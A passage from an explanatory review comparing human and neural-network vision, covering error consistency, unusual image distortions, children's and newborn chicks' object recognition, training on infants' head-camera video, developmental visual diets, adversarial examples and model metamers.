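None of these scores shows whether people and networks fail on the same pictures. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, proposed measuring this with error consistency. The calculation starts from the share of pictures on which two perceivers agree, in the sense that both are right or both are wrong. Some agreement will happen by luck:

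agreement expected by chance = (accuracy of A × accuracy of B) + (error rate of A × error rate of B)

Error consistency is the agreement beyond chance, as a share of the most there could be:

error consistency = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose two people each name 80 out of 100 pictures correctly. By chance, we'd expect both to be right on 64 pictures (0.8 × 0.8) and both to be wrong on 4 (0.2 × 0.2), so they would agree on 68%. If they actually agree on 80%, their error consistency is (0.80 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68), or 0.375. Of each person's 20 mistakes, 10 are on pictures the other also got wrong, compared with 4 expected by chance.

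Error consistency can reach 1 only if both perceivers are equally accurate. If a person gets 75% of the pictures right and a network 54%, they must disagree on at least 21% of them, and their error consistency can't exceed about 0.56. A low value may therefore partly reflect a difference in accuracy, despite the correction for chance.

On the conflict pictures, people's error consistency with one another averaged 0.331. Between people and ResNet-50 it was 0.068, barely above chance. CORnet-S, a network modelled on the primate visual system, had an error consistency of only 0.066 with people, but 0.711 with ResNet-50. The networks' errors were more alike than people's were, even when the networks had quite different designs.

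This is good evidence that those networks and people were not doing the same thing. A high value would be weaker evidence that they were, because people and networks can make the same mistake, such as the rotating snakes illusion, through different mechanisms.

We also learn little from this measure about ordinary photographs, because people and networks make few mistakes on them. Both got about 96% of unaltered ImageNet pictures right. Geirhos and colleagues calculated error consistency for these pictures, but with responses from only two people. Most of what we know about shared mistakes therefore comes from strange pictures that people rarely see outside a laboratory. People in these experiments also see a single main object for a fraction of a second or a few seconds and pick an answer from a short list, whereas someone looking at a real street can move closer, look again and use the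 rest of the scene.

### Distortions that networks have not practised

Older experiments often used blur and noise, which were unfamiliar to networks trained on ImageNet. Many networks are now trained on hundreds of millions or billions of pictures from the web, and plenty of those are blurred or noisy. A good score on a blur or noise test may only show that the network was trained on similar pictures.

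In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) therefore invented six distortions that should be rare even on the web. One turns the photograph into a mosaic of tiny unrelated pictures with matching colours. Another covers it with small pieces of other photographs, which hide more than 90% of the object at the strongest setting. The other four draw the picture in bent vertical lines, shift parts of it sideways, cover it with geometric shapes, or brighten and darken it in a checkerboard pattern. Nineteen students had 2.5 seconds to look at each picture and could earn a bonus for accuracy.

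The best network got 67.5% right across all the distortions, ahead of the best human score of 55.2% and the human average of 47.0%. In similar experiments a few years earlier, people had been far ahead. GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, scored 54.1%, while an improved version of ResNet-50 scored only 20%. The machines' advantage varied widely with the type of distortion. On checkerboard pictures, the best network scored 99% and the best person 63%, but on mosaics the best person was slightly ahead, 58% to 54%.

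Li and colleagues suspect that networks recognised some of the covered objects from the remaining background, though they didn't test this. They showed that the distorted pictures still contained usable information. After training on the same distortions, a large network improved from 51% to 94% on pictures made of vertical lines.

Error consistency between the networks and people ranged from about 0.15 to 0.45 (the paper's main text gives 0 to 0.4). Li and colleagues conclude that networks have become more accurate without becoming more human-like, and that they use different strategies from people.

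The conclusion may be right, but this experiment can't establish it. Each person saw different pictures, so there was only one human answer per picture and no way to calculate how consistent people were with one another. Without that baseline, we can't say that 0.45, the top of the range, is low. It is higher than the 0.331 that people reached among themselves on the conflict pictures, though the two numbers aren't directly comparable because the pictures were different.

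### A scale based on human difficulty

Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, provide such a baseline, using laboratory data from earlier experiments. They also deal with another problem, which is that different distortions have no common unit. Nobody can say whether a certain amount of blur is "more" distortion than a certain loss of contrast. Xu and colleagues use people's own accuracy as the unit:

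difficulty score = (average log odds of a correct answer on distorted pictures − average on clear pictures) ÷ spread of the log odds on clear pictures

On clear pictures, people's log odds averaged 2.14, or about 89% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.28. A distortion that cuts their accuracy to 50% has log odds of 0, which is about 7.6 standard deviations below that average, so its score is about −7.6. The more negative the score, the harder people find the pictures.

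The team scored 65 combinations of distortion and strength, and used a statistical procedure to sort them into four groups: roughly as easy as clear pictures, moderately hard, very hard and unrecognisable. The team left out the last group because people were guessing, and it makes little sense to compare how a network and a person fail on pictures that neither can recognise.

They then compared 31 networks with people on moderately hard and very hard pictures. Almost every network matched people less closely than people matched one another on which pictures were difficult. Networks trained on both pictures and text, including CLIP, came closest to people overall. Convolutional networks made more human-like errors than vision transformers on moderately hard pictures, but the order reversed on very hard ones. Under heavy blur or noise, the convolutional networks' error consistency with people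 was close to zero. A study that pools results from mild and severe distortions could miss this reversal.

When a person and a network both misidentified a moderately hard picture, some networks gave the same wrong answer as the person almost as often as another person would. Certain distortions seem to make an object look like one particular other thing to both people and machines.

The human baseline is rather imprecise because only four people classified the pictures for each combination. The results also don't explain why some networks are more human-like. CLIP differs from an ordinary ImageNet network in how much it has seen, what its developers trained it to do, and often its design. Xu and colleagues say they can't separate the effects of design and training.

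The networks are also getting old. Li and colleagues tested GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, which date from 2024, and Xu and colleagues included no general-purpose chat model. It is still unknown whether the strongest models of 2026 make more human-like mistakes on these pictures.

### Children and distorted pictures

People might cope well with distorted pictures only because they've had decades of practice with rain, fog and bad light. If so, young children should be much worse at it than adults. Huber, Geirhos and Wichmann (2023) tested this in *The developmental trajectory of object recognition robustness* with 146 children aged 4 to 15 and nine adults. They turned the experiment into a game in which each child saw a picture for 0.3 seconds and then pointed to one of 16 icons. Some children saw pictures in which up to 35% of the pixels had turned black or white. Others saw pictures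 with warped contours, or conflict pictures like the cat with elephant skin.

Four- to six-year-olds made more mistakes than adults, even on clear pictures. Much of the difference came from a few categories. The youngest children recognised only 36% of clear pictures of clocks, compared with 97% for adults, but they were nearly as good as adults at recognising aeroplanes. As the distortion increased, the youngest children lost about the same share of their accuracy as adults did. They also did better on distorted pictures than networks trained only on ImageNet.

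Children of all ages had a shape bias between 88% and 97%, but they answered by pointing to icons, so Burgert's objection to the 2018 experiment applies here too. The evidence from shared mistakes is stronger. Five-year-olds' mistakes were much more like adults' mistakes than networks' were. On pictures with black and white pixels, error consistency averaged 0.361 between people of different age groups and 0.127 between people and networks.

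Huber and colleagues then estimated how many pictures a child has seen. One generous method counts every fixation, or pause of the eyes, at around three per second. By this count, the group aged 13 to 15 had seen about 779 million pictures. The only network in the study to match their accuracy on distorted pictures had processed 7.2 billion, about nine times as many. But consecutive fixations often show the same scene, and counting a new picture only every few seconds makes the gap much larger. The gap can also shrink if we ignore repeated passes through the same training pictures. By one method that does this, a network trained on 14 million photographs needed about as many pictures as a child of six or seven.

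Only three adults took part in each version of the experiment, and the team used only photographs that at least two adults had recognised in earlier studies. This selection probably favoured people over networks. The youngest participants were four years old, so the results can't show how much of this ability is present at birth.

Practice helps people to some extent. Jang and Tong (2025), in *Category-specific perceptual learning of robust object recognition modelled using deep neural networks*, trained participants on a few hundred noisy pictures of objects. The participants were already good at recognising such pictures, and they improved with training, but only on the categories they had practised.

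Huber and colleagues suggest two reasons, besides a head start from evolution, why children might need fewer pictures than networks do. When children dream or imagine, they may reuse what they have already seen. Or their experience may be better to learn from, since a child sees a cup from many angles, decides where to look and can pick the cup up, whereas most networks learn from unconnected photographs. This experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, because its networks never received the kind of input a child does.

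## Training machines on what a chick or a child sees

Researchers give a machine the same experience as a young animal and check what difference remains, to find out whether children need fewer pictures than machines because of their brains or because of their experience. Chicks are useful for this because a laboratory can control everything they see, whereas nobody can record everything a child sees from birth.

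### One object in an empty room

Justin Wood's laboratory at Indiana University works with chicks because they can walk on the day they hatch and need no parent. They also imprint, meaning they become attached to the first conspicuous thing they see and try to stay near it. *Modeling Object Recognition in Newborn Chicks using Deep Neural Networks* (Lee, Pak and Wood, 2021) describes the 2013 experiment that the laboratory's later comparisons rely on. Thirty-five chicks hatched in darkness, and each then spent a week alone in a chamber with two large screens. The only object in the chamber was virtual and turned back and forth through 60 degrees every six seconds.

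In the second week, the familiar object appeared on one screen and an unfamiliar object on the other. A computer scored the trial as correct if the chick spent more time near the familiar one. The objects appeared from 12 ranges of angles, 11 of them new to the chick. Some new views were so different that, pixel by pixel, the unfamiliar object was closer to what the chick had seen before. The chicks scored 79% on the familiar views and 69% on the new ones, compared with 50% for guessing, according to Lee, Gujarathi and Wood (2021), in *Controlled-rearing studies of newborn chicks and deep neural networks*.

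Wood's team then built a copy of the chamber with video game software. A simulated animal moved around inside, turning its body and tilting its head, while the software saved pictures from the animal's camera. Networks with random starting numbers learned from these pictures alone, without labels. In one method, the training program adjusted the network so that pictures taken within 0.3 seconds of each other produced similar outputs and pictures from other moments produced different ones. Pictures taken that close together usually show the same object, so the network learns to produce similar outputs for different views of one object.

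To test a network, the researchers stopped its training and added a read-out, a small program that learns to tell from the network's output which of the two objects a picture shows. They trained the read-out on 11 of the 12 ranges of angles and tested it on the remaining one. *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks* (Pandey, Lee and colleagues, 2024) compares five training methods for convolutional networks, using 10,000 pictures from each version of the chick's environment. Average scores ranged from 68.5% to 82.6%. Networks that learned from the timing of pictures tended to do badly on the same views as the chicks did.

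*Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?* (Pandey, Wood and Wood, 2023) repeated the comparison with vision transformers, which are reputed to need more data because their design doesn't assume that neighbouring parts of a picture belong together. After training on 80,000 pictures, the transformers did as well as the chicks or better. The laboratory concluded that neither kind of network needed more data than a newborn chick.

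### How equal the comparison was

Whether the networks needed more data than the chicks depends on whether we count distinct pictures or every presentation of a picture. If a chick's brain takes in ten pictures a second and the chick sleeps half the time, it receives about 430,000 pictures a day, or three million in the first week. The transformers had only 80,000 pictures, but they went through them 100 times, which makes eight million presentations, more than twice the chick's total. Nobody knows which count is right, partly because a sleeping chick may also go over what it has seen.

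The read-out is a bigger problem because it learned from labelled pictures of both objects, while the chicks got no labels and had never seen the second object before the test. With a read-out, even an untrained 34-layer network scored 76.1%, which is more than the chicks managed on new views. Networks trained on video from adults' head cameras did about as well as networks trained in the virtual chamber, though a chick raised in a kitchen would have no reason to prefer either object. The test therefore measured how easily a read-out could tell the two objects apart, not whether the network recognised the object it was trained on.

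*Parallel development* answers this in two ways. A network with only four layers scored 52.5% before training, which is close to guessing, and 77.2% afterwards, so most of this network's accuracy above chance came from training on pictures from the chamber. The team also ran a test without labels, in which they trained a program to redraw pictures from the network's output. The training pictures showed only the familiar object from the familiar angles. If the network recognises that object from a new angle, the program should redraw it with fewer errors than it makes on the unfamiliar object.

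The convolutional network and three of the four transformers made smaller errors on the familiar object, but the difference was small. If the errors follow a bell curve, the published statistics for the convolutional network imply that a random picture of the familiar object produced a smaller error than a random picture of the unfamiliar one only about 57% of the time.

Telling two objects apart in a white room is also a narrow task, and success at it doesn't mean the network could learn everything else a chick learns. But the experiments show that a network can recognise an object from a new angle without first processing thousands of kinds of object.

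Chicks can fail in ways that we might have blamed on a machine's odd design. Networks trained on photographs often do badly on sketches. In *The Development of Object Recognition Requires Experience with the Surface Features of Objects*, chicks raised with a single virtual object recognised objects that had surfaces but did not recognise line drawings of them.

### Learning words from one child's video

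Researchers can't raise a child in a white room, but parents can record what a child sees with a small head-mounted camera. *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child* (Vong, Wang and colleagues, 2024) trained a network on 61 hours of such video, recorded while one child was between 6 and 25 months old. The recordings cover about 1% of the child's waking hours in that period and contain 600,000 video frames and 37,500 transcribed utterances.

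The system had one network for pictures and another for words. Training adjusted them so that a frame and the words spoken at that moment produced similar lists of numbers, while frames and words from different moments produced dissimilar ones. CLIP learns the same way, but it had 400 million captioned pictures from the web.

In the test, the system was given a word such as "ball" and had to choose the matching picture from four. On frames from the child's own video, covering 22 categories, it was right 61.6% of the time, compared with 66.7% for CLIP and 25% for guessing. When the researchers shuffled the utterances so they no longer matched the frames, accuracy fell to 26.7%. The system had therefore learned the words from what was in view when people said them.

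Some of the system's mistakes can be explained by what the child was doing. For example, the child's family mostly said "hand" while the child was playing with sand, and the system linked the word to sand.

Brenden Lake, the senior researcher, told Scientific American that today's models don't need as much input as they get. That is true for recognising a ball in a familiar living room, but the system trained on the child's recordings did much worse than CLIP on pictures of single objects against a white background. It scored 34.7% and CLIP scored 99.4%, even though the names of all 64 object categories were in the recordings. The child's video had no pictures like these, which were common in CLIP's enormous training set.

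The result might also have depended on that one child. Vong and Lake (2025), in *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning*, used speech recognition software to transcribe more than 500 hours of video from three children, including the first. They trained systems of several designs separately on each child's video, and all could learn links between words and objects. Which child's video a system learned from mattered more than its design.

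### Learning how things move

Catching a falling cup takes a more basic kind of seeing than knowing the word "cup". Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026) asked whether a network could learn this kind of seeing from video of what children see, in *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*. They used 868 hours of video from 34 children, equal to about three months of one child's waking life.

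During training, the network received two frames recorded a fraction of a second apart, with 90% of the second frame hidden, and had to fill in the hidden part. The first frame shows what everything looks like, so the few visible patches of the second mainly provide clues about what has moved. If one patch of a cup has shifted to the left, the network has to shift the rest of the cup too in order to predict the second frame well.

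The researchers could then get answers from the network without training a read-out on labelled examples of the task, an approach they call "zero-shot". To find the edges of an object, they moved one patch of it in an imaginary next frame and checked which other parts of the picture the network moved with it. To judge distance, they gave the network two views from slightly different positions, like those from our two eyes, and compared how far each point had shifted.

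The network was right more than 90% of the time about which of two points was further away. This was better than GPT-4o and about as good as specialised programs that estimate distance from a single picture, although those programs did not have a second view, as the network did. It found the edges of objects about as well as some systems trained on large numbers of hand-labelled pictures, but not as well as the best of them. It also scored close to 100% on most parts of a test about what happens when a hand pushes, lifts or separates objects. That test was lenient because a prediction passed if it was closer to the real outcome than the starting picture was.

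Aw and colleagues also trained the network on 132 hours of video from a single child, about two weeks of waking life, and it did about as well on most tasks. This held even when the network went through the video only once, in order of the child's age, with clips shuffled over no more than a day. This addresses the objection about repeated passes better than the chick experiments could. *Continual Visual and Verbal Learning Through a Child's Egocentric Input* (2026) describes a similar result from Yang and Ren, whose networks learned well from a single pass when they could store a small share of the earlier frames.

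V-JEPA2, a video model from Meta, scored close to 100% on most of the physics test after its usual training on internet video, but scored lower after training on the children's video. Aw and colleagues' own network also did much worse when they hid equal shares of both frames. How much data a machine needs therefore depends partly on what its developers train it to predict.

The researchers also supplied some of the network's ability by writing the procedures for getting answers out of it. They suggest that evolution may have built similar procedures into the brain. The experiment doesn't test this, and nobody has yet run matching tests on children. The network doesn't learn what anything is called, and it handles only two frames at a time, so it can't keep track of a toy that has rolled behind the sofa.

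### Starting out with poor eyesight

A head camera records a sharper world than the baby wearing it sees. Newborns have blurred vision, miss faint contrasts and detect little colour. Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, tested whether this poor start is useful. From decades of eyesight measurements, they made a schedule for altering training pictures that runs from birth to age 25. The rule for colour is the simplest:

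picture shown = (1 − colour sensitivity) × grey version + colour sensitivity × colour version

Colour sensitivity starts at 0 and rises to 1. For sharpness, the software blurs each picture, and the blur decreases as the simulated child grows up. On a picture 224 pixels wide, the formula gives a blur of about 9 pixels for 20/600 eyesight, which is roughly a newborn's, and 0.3 pixels for normal adult eyesight. For contrast, the software splits the picture into wave patterns, from coarse to fine, and deletes those too faint for a child of that age to see.

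The team trained ResNet-50 on 1.5 million photographs of everyday things. With ordinary training, the network had a shape bias of 34%, compared with about 96% for adults. One version of the schedule raised the network's shape bias to 70% and improved its accuracy on normal photographs from 63% to 65%. A second version raised shape bias to 83% but lowered accuracy by about four points, and the version with the strongest shape bias reached 90%. The network's design was the same throughout.

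Earlier experiments of this kind had concentrated on blur, but contrast had a larger effect on shape bias. In separate runs, blur alone brought shape bias to 41% and contrast alone to 73%. Coarse patterns can be too faint to carry much information about shape, and the contrast rule removes such patterns while blur leaves them in. The network also relied less on shape when the team used the same alterations in random order.

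Lu and colleagues tested networks on images in which the parts of a landscape or street scene are arranged to form a hidden shape. Their most shape-biased network identified 36% of the shapes, compared with 9% for an ordinary ResNet-50, 15% for GPT-4o and 21% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. These results are better evidence of shape recognition than a higher shape bias, which may only reflect worse recognition of textures.

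The balanced version was also about twice as accurate as the ordinary network on photographs with severe noise, blur or bad weather. Its training pictures were blurred, so the result for blur may only reflect practice, but they contained no added noise or snow. The balanced version was also more accurate on adversarial examples, which are pictures altered to make a model misread them, in ways people hardly notice. On examples made with one standard method, its accuracy was 39%, compared with 11% for the ordinary network.

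None of this reduced the amount of data the network needed. The balanced schedule covers two months of childhood in each pass through the photographs, so reaching age 25 takes 150 passes, or 225 million presentations of labelled images.

Cai, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes*, used no labels during the main training. In their CATDiet, pictures go from grey to colour and from blurred to sharp, and the network learns to treat neighbouring video frames as alike. They then scored the network's errors on distorted pictures, where lower is better. Going from grey to colour scored 84.8, compared with 90.8 for full colour throughout and 94.1 for going from colour to grey. All three parts of CATDiet together scored 72.0.

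Those networks learned from tidy videos that circle one object at a time. Cai and colleagues also trained four networks on about 35,000 frames from a child's head camera, using an extended version in which ordinary training follows the diet. All four became better at naming objects in that child's surroundings, by 0.5 to 8 percentage points. Shape bias rose by 0.1 to 9 points, but to no more than 45%. One network became worse at recognising silhouettes, dropping from 54% to 41%. The shape and silhouette tests used only three categories of object, so these figures are rough, but they suggest that the large gains Lu and colleagues reported don't carry over easily to the messy video from a child's camera.

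Some evidence from people is consistent with the results from the diets. Children born with cataracts, who start to see only after an operation, skip the stage of newborn eyesight. They can later tell faces apart by their details but have trouble noticing changes in the spacing between features. But they also spent weeks or months with hardly any sight, which could have caused the problem by itself.

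### The same few cups

Developers usually try to collect training pictures of as many different objects as they can. A baby's experience is much more repetitive. The psychologist Carolyn Mervis kept a diary of the things her one-year-old son knew as "duck", and three objects dominated it: a toy mallard, a soap dish and a Donald Duck sweet dispenser.

Ramirez, Clerkin and colleagues (2025), in *A solution to generalized learning from small training sets*, checked whether this is typical. They searched head-camera pictures from 87 mealtimes of 14 infants aged 7 to 11 months for eight kinds of object, such as cups, spoons and chairs. On average, the three most common objects of a kind made up 78% of an infant's views of that kind. But the same cup can look very different when it is upside down, half hidden or lying on the floor, so the infants' pictures formed linked clusters of similar views.

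The team then built small training sets of animal faces and computer-drawn objects. Some sets showed a few individuals many times from varied angles and a few others less often, while other sets showed every individual equally often. Networks trained on the repetitive sets were about four percentage points more accurate at classifying animals and objects that were not in their training sets. This small advantage appeared with all three network designs and both types of picture. A child who repeatedly sees one cup may likewise be learning how any cup's appearance can change.

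In this experiment, networks learned from labelled pictures, none of which came from the infants. Ramirez and colleagues say the idea still needs to be tested on babies.

### What still separates the machines from the child

These experiments suggest that machines don't need large amounts of data for everything they learn. A few hundred hours of children's video can be enough for following movement, judging distance and finding the edges of things. Altering the training pictures to imitate a child's developing eyesight can largely remove ResNet-50's preference for texture over shape, so that preference isn't built into the network. This doesn't make its vision human, because a network can choose shape as often as people do and still fail on different pictures than people do.

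The clearest gap is in applying names to new things. Infants aged 6 to 12 months look towards a picture of the thing someone names, even if they have never seen that example. The system trained on one child's video did this only slightly better than chance for many of its words. *BabyVLM-V2* (2025) reports that a model trained on babies' video did very poorly on video from adults' head cameras, which shows other homes and workplaces from higher up.

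Missing data may explain part of this gap. The child in the 2024 study had about a hundred times as much waking experience as the camera recorded, and could also touch, taste and hear, while the system was trained only on still frames and transcripts. A fair test would need a nearly complete record of a childhood, which nobody has. The largest collection mentioned here totals three months of recordings from 34 children.

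Even with more video, a network would not choose what to look at, as a child does. A baby who wants to know what is inside a cup turns it over, and the camera records a useful view as a result. Vong and colleagues acknowledge that their system owes some of its success to the child's actions and attention. The same is true of every network trained on head-camera video. In the chick experiments, the simulated animal wandered without a goal, so the networks did not have this help, but they also could not learn where to look.

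## Inputs computed to make people and machines disagree

Even a complete record of a childhood would be only a sample of what there is to see, and could easily miss the inputs on which people and machines disagree most. Researchers can compute such inputs. They keep the trained network unchanged and have a program adjust a picture, a little at a time, until the network gives the output they want. Then they ask people what the picture shows. This can prove that a disagreement exists, but it can't show how often anyone would come across it by accident.

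### Small changes that switch the answer

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) reported in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that they could make a network misclassify a picture by changing it in a way people could hardly see. They found the change by searching for whatever most increased the network's error. The same change could also mislead a second network trained on different pictures, so the weakness wasn't specific to the first network.

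In symbols, if x is the original picture, c its correct label and δ the change, then x + δ is an adversarial example when

network's label for (x + δ) ≠ c, and size of δ ≤ ε

The limit ε is meant to keep the change too small for people to notice. One common limit for small pictures lets each colour value change by at most 8 steps on a scale from 0 to 255. A network's robust accuracy is the share of test pictures that it labels correctly and for which no δ within the limit changes the label. Nobody can try every δ, so researchers run several strong searches and count the correctly labelled pictures for which none of them finds a δ that works. A better search may later lower this figure.

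Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that networks are vulnerable because they behave almost linearly, so small effects add up. A picture contains thousands of colour values. Changing one slightly barely affects the output, but a search can choose whether to raise or lower each value so that all the effects push the output the same way. With random noise of the same size, most of the effects cancel out.

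The near-linearity of networks probably doesn't fully explain these inputs. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) point out that searches for them work better with many small steps than with a single step. If networks were close to linear, one step should work about as well.

The usual defence is adversarial training, in which developers compute such changes during training and adjust the network until it labels the changed inputs correctly. Researchers call the resulting networks robust, but they mean robust only to small changes of the kind used in training.

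### Patterns that people don't notice

Adding up small effects may explain how a tiny change can switch a network's answer, but it doesn't tell us what in the change the network responds to. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that it responds to real patterns in photographs, which help to predict the label but mean nothing to people. They define a feature as any number calculated from a picture, such as a score for how furry it looks. If cats have the label +1 and everything else has −1, a feature is useful when

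average of (label × feature) > 0

A useful feature is also robust if this average stays above zero after someone makes the worst allowed change to every picture. A non-robust feature is useful until someone makes such changes. Ordinary training rewards only usefulness, so it doesn't favor ears or a tail over a faint pattern that predicts the label equally well.

To test the idea, the team trained networks on pictures with labels that looked wrong. They began with CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten categories. For each training photograph, they picked a category at random, computed a small change that made an ordinary network choose that category, and gave the changed picture that label. A picture that anyone would call a dog might now be labeled "cat". They trained a new network on only these pictures and tested it on unaltered photographs with correct labels. It got 63.3%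 right, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% for guessing.

In a harder version, the team assigned the new labels by a fixed rule, so all dogs, for example, got the same wrong label. A network that learned from the visible dogs would then get every real dog wrong. The new network still scored 43.7%. On a simplified version of ImageNet, the scores were 87.9% with random labels and 64.4% with the fixed rule.

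The new network could have learned the right answers only from the small changes, so those changes must contain information that also holds for ordinary photographs. On this account, a network misled by a tiny change is relying on a regularity that people miss, much as a bee relies on ultraviolet patterns, rather than malfunctioning. This would also explain why an adversarial example for one network often works on another, since both have probably learned the same patterns. Ilyas and colleagues compared five network designs and found that the original network's adversarial examples most often misled the designs that had learned most from the relabelled pictures.

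Other researchers have challenged parts of this account. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) disputes that the patterns are useful in any general sense, because the networks that supplied them had learned from labelled pictures. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) found that some adversarial examples don't depend on such patterns. They trained four more copies of a network, differing only in their random starting numbers. A change that exploits a real pattern in photographs should affect the copies too, but many of the smallest successful changes had little effect on them. Larger changes mostly worked on the copies too.

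Crawford and colleagues call the first sort "adversarial bugs", because they exploit flaws in one network. When the team computed changes that would not carry over to the copies, slightly flipping, cropping, rotating or recolouring the picture restored the right label about 86% of the time. With ordinary adversarial examples, the wrong label remained after the same edits 95% of the time. A strange answer may therefore come from a flaw in a single network or from something that many networks can detect and people can't, and only an answer of the second kind is evidence about machine perception in general.

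Ilyas and colleagues also tried to remove the non-robust patterns from the training pictures, and reported that ordinary training on the cleaned set produced fairly robust networks. When Crawford and colleagues repeated this with changes limited to 8 steps per colour value, robust accuracy was only 2.0%, compared with 61.6% after adversarial training. The cleaned pictures still contained non-robust features.

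### How much a network labels "cat"

Salvatore and colleagues start from a different question, which is how varied the pictures are that a network would label "cat", whether or not they look like photographs. They define the network's perceptual manifold for cats as

all pictures x for which P("cat" | x) > 0.9

Researchers collected examples from the set of all images that a network labels "cat" with more than 90% confidence. They started with random coloured noise and had a program adjust it in small steps until the network's confidence passed that level. For ordinary networks, the resulting images still look like noise to people.

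They then measured the number of dimensions of this set, meaning roughly how many independent ways its members can differ. A CIFAR-10 picture has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers, so no set of such pictures can have more than 3,072 dimensions. One of the team's two measures starts from the variance, or spread, of the pictures along each of 3,072 perpendicular directions:

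dimension = (sum of the variances)² ÷ (sum of the squared variances)

If the pictures vary equally in three directions and not at all in the others, this gives 3² ÷ 3, or 3. If nearly all the variation lies in one direction, the result is close to 1.

Natural photographs of a category such as cats have about 10 dimensions by the first measure and about 20 by the second, which compares each picture's distances to its two nearest neighbours. The pictures that an ordinary network labelled "cat" had about 3,060 dimensions by the first measure. That network had 95% accuracy on normal photographs but zero robust accuracy.

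A set that extends in almost every direction is close to everything. In a room, a random point is usually nearer to a large sheet of cloth than to a taut thread. Salvatore and colleagues worked this out for simple, egg-shaped sets. If we scale colour values to run from 0 to 1, two random pictures differ in each value by an average squared amount of 1/6. Their total squared distance therefore averages 3,072 ÷ 6, or 512. A set with d dimensions lets us close most of the gap in d directions, which leaves

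average squared distance ≈ (3,072 − d) ÷ 6 + a correction for the set's limited extent

The first part is 509 for a set with 20 dimensions and 2 for a set with 3,060. With the correction, the total in the team's simulation fell from about 500 for thin sets to about 50 for sets that fill the space. If the "cat", "dog" and "truck" sets all fill the space in this way, every picture is near all three, and a small change can reach whichever one is the target.

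The simplified model can't explain adversarial examples by itself. Changing every colour value by 8 steps out of 255 moves a picture by a squared distance of about 3, far less than 50. Measurements on real networks are more convincing. The team recorded how far random noise had to move before a network gave it a particular label. The squared distance fell from about 600 for the sets with the fewest dimensions towards zero for those with the most. Starting from natural photographs instead of noise gave slightly shorter distances.

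The 18 networks ranged from completely vulnerable to highly robust. As the team had predicted, the more robust ones had sets with fewer dimensions. But even for the most robust networks, the first measure gave about 250 dimensions, compared with 10 for natural photographs. For a few categories with especially low values, such as deer at 80, the search began to produce pictures in which a person can make out the animal. The link between robustness and fewer dimensions is only a correlation. Nobody had trained the networks to reduce the number of dimensions, so we don't know whether doing that would make a network robust.

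The same gap appears with larger pictures. An ordinary ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet filled more than 130,000 of 150,528 dimensions. CLIP, which came close to people on many tests with altered photographs, filled more than 135,000, and the number was about the same for "a photo of a bedroom" as for a string of random letters. A picture counted as a match for CLIP only if its similarity to the text was at least 0.6. Real photographs score around 0.3 with simple descriptions, so CLIP rated the noise a better match for "a photo of a bedroom" than photographs usually are for their descriptions.

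The comparison with people has a weakness, because it uses natural photographs to represent human perception. People also recognise cats in sketches, cartoons, soft toys and clouds, which a collection of cat photographs leaves out. They still see a cat in a photograph with faint speckle added, and speckle can vary in all 3,072 directions. Strictly speaking, the set of pictures that people call "cat" therefore has as many dimensions as the network's, although it doesn't extend far in most of them.

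The two sets of pictures also came from different procedures. The network's examples began as noise and stopped changing as soon as they passed the threshold, so they kept most of the noise's variety. Nobody can run the same search on a person, so the figures of 10 and 3,060 don't fairly measure how different people and networks are. The difference is still real, because people would not call coloured noise a cat, however many sketches and toys were added to their set.

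### Noise that a network treats as a photograph

A search can also try to match much more than the label. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) looked for inputs that produce nearly the same response inside a network as a natural picture or sound. Metamers are physically different inputs that a perceiver treats as the same. For example, a mixture of red and green light on a screen can look identical to pure yellow light to people.

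The team chose a layer of the network and recorded its response to an image, such as a photograph of a bear. They then adjusted random noise until the layer responded in almost the same way. Every later layer depends only on this layer's output, so those layers also respond similarly and the final label is the same. If people ignore the same differences as the network, they should recognise the result as a bear.

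People usually recognised metamers made from early layers. With metamers from late layers, they were close to chance when choosing among 16 categories, and this was true of all ten standard vision networks in the first experiments. Two speech-recognition networks gave a similar result. People listened to two-second clips and tried to identify the word in the middle from a list of 793, but metamers from the late layers sounded like noise to them.

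Training a network on pictures with misleading textures, which raises its shape bias, did not make its metamers more recognisable. Training without labels didn't help much at the late layers, and networks trained on much larger datasets had the same problem. Adversarial training did make metamers easier to recognise, while training with random changes of the same size as the adversarial ones did not. But among 25 adversarially trained networks, the more robust ones did not have significantly more recognisable metamers, so the benefit doesn't seem to come from robustness itself.

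Like people, other networks usually couldn't recognise an ordinary network's late-layer metamers. Across all the vision and hearing networks, the metamers that were hard for people were mostly hard for other networks too. Much of the apparent difference between people and machines is therefore specific to a single network, which differs from other networks as well as from people.

Individual people might have such peculiarities too. Feather and colleagues couldn't check, because the search requires access to all of a system's internal responses. Their main argument against this possibility is that some changes to training and design greatly reduced the peculiarities, so a system can recognise things without having them. That is reasonable, but it isn't direct evidence about people.

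*MAME* (Kamao, Ono and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to search for human metamers directly. A program altered a picture step by step, using each person's answers to decide how much to alter it next, until it found how far the picture could change before that person noticed. The program used only 18 directions of change, which still came from a network. People also had to spot a difference, not name an object, so the experiment couldn't have found noise that a particular person mistakes for a bear.

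*A New Kind of Adversarial Example* describes a search that makes large, visible changes to a photograph without changing the label the network gives it. On CIFAR-10, the network's accuracy stayed at 100% as the pictures turned into coloured noise, while the accuracy of a second network, used as a stand-in for human viewers, fell to about 49%. Adversarial training did not prevent this. The only direct evidence about people is a pilot in which five participants also found the pictures hard to recognise.

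### Pictures that split two networks

Judging a network by how it labels noise is a little unfair, because its developers trained it to tell cats from trucks but not to recognize when a picture shows no object at all. A better test would use pictures that look like something to people.

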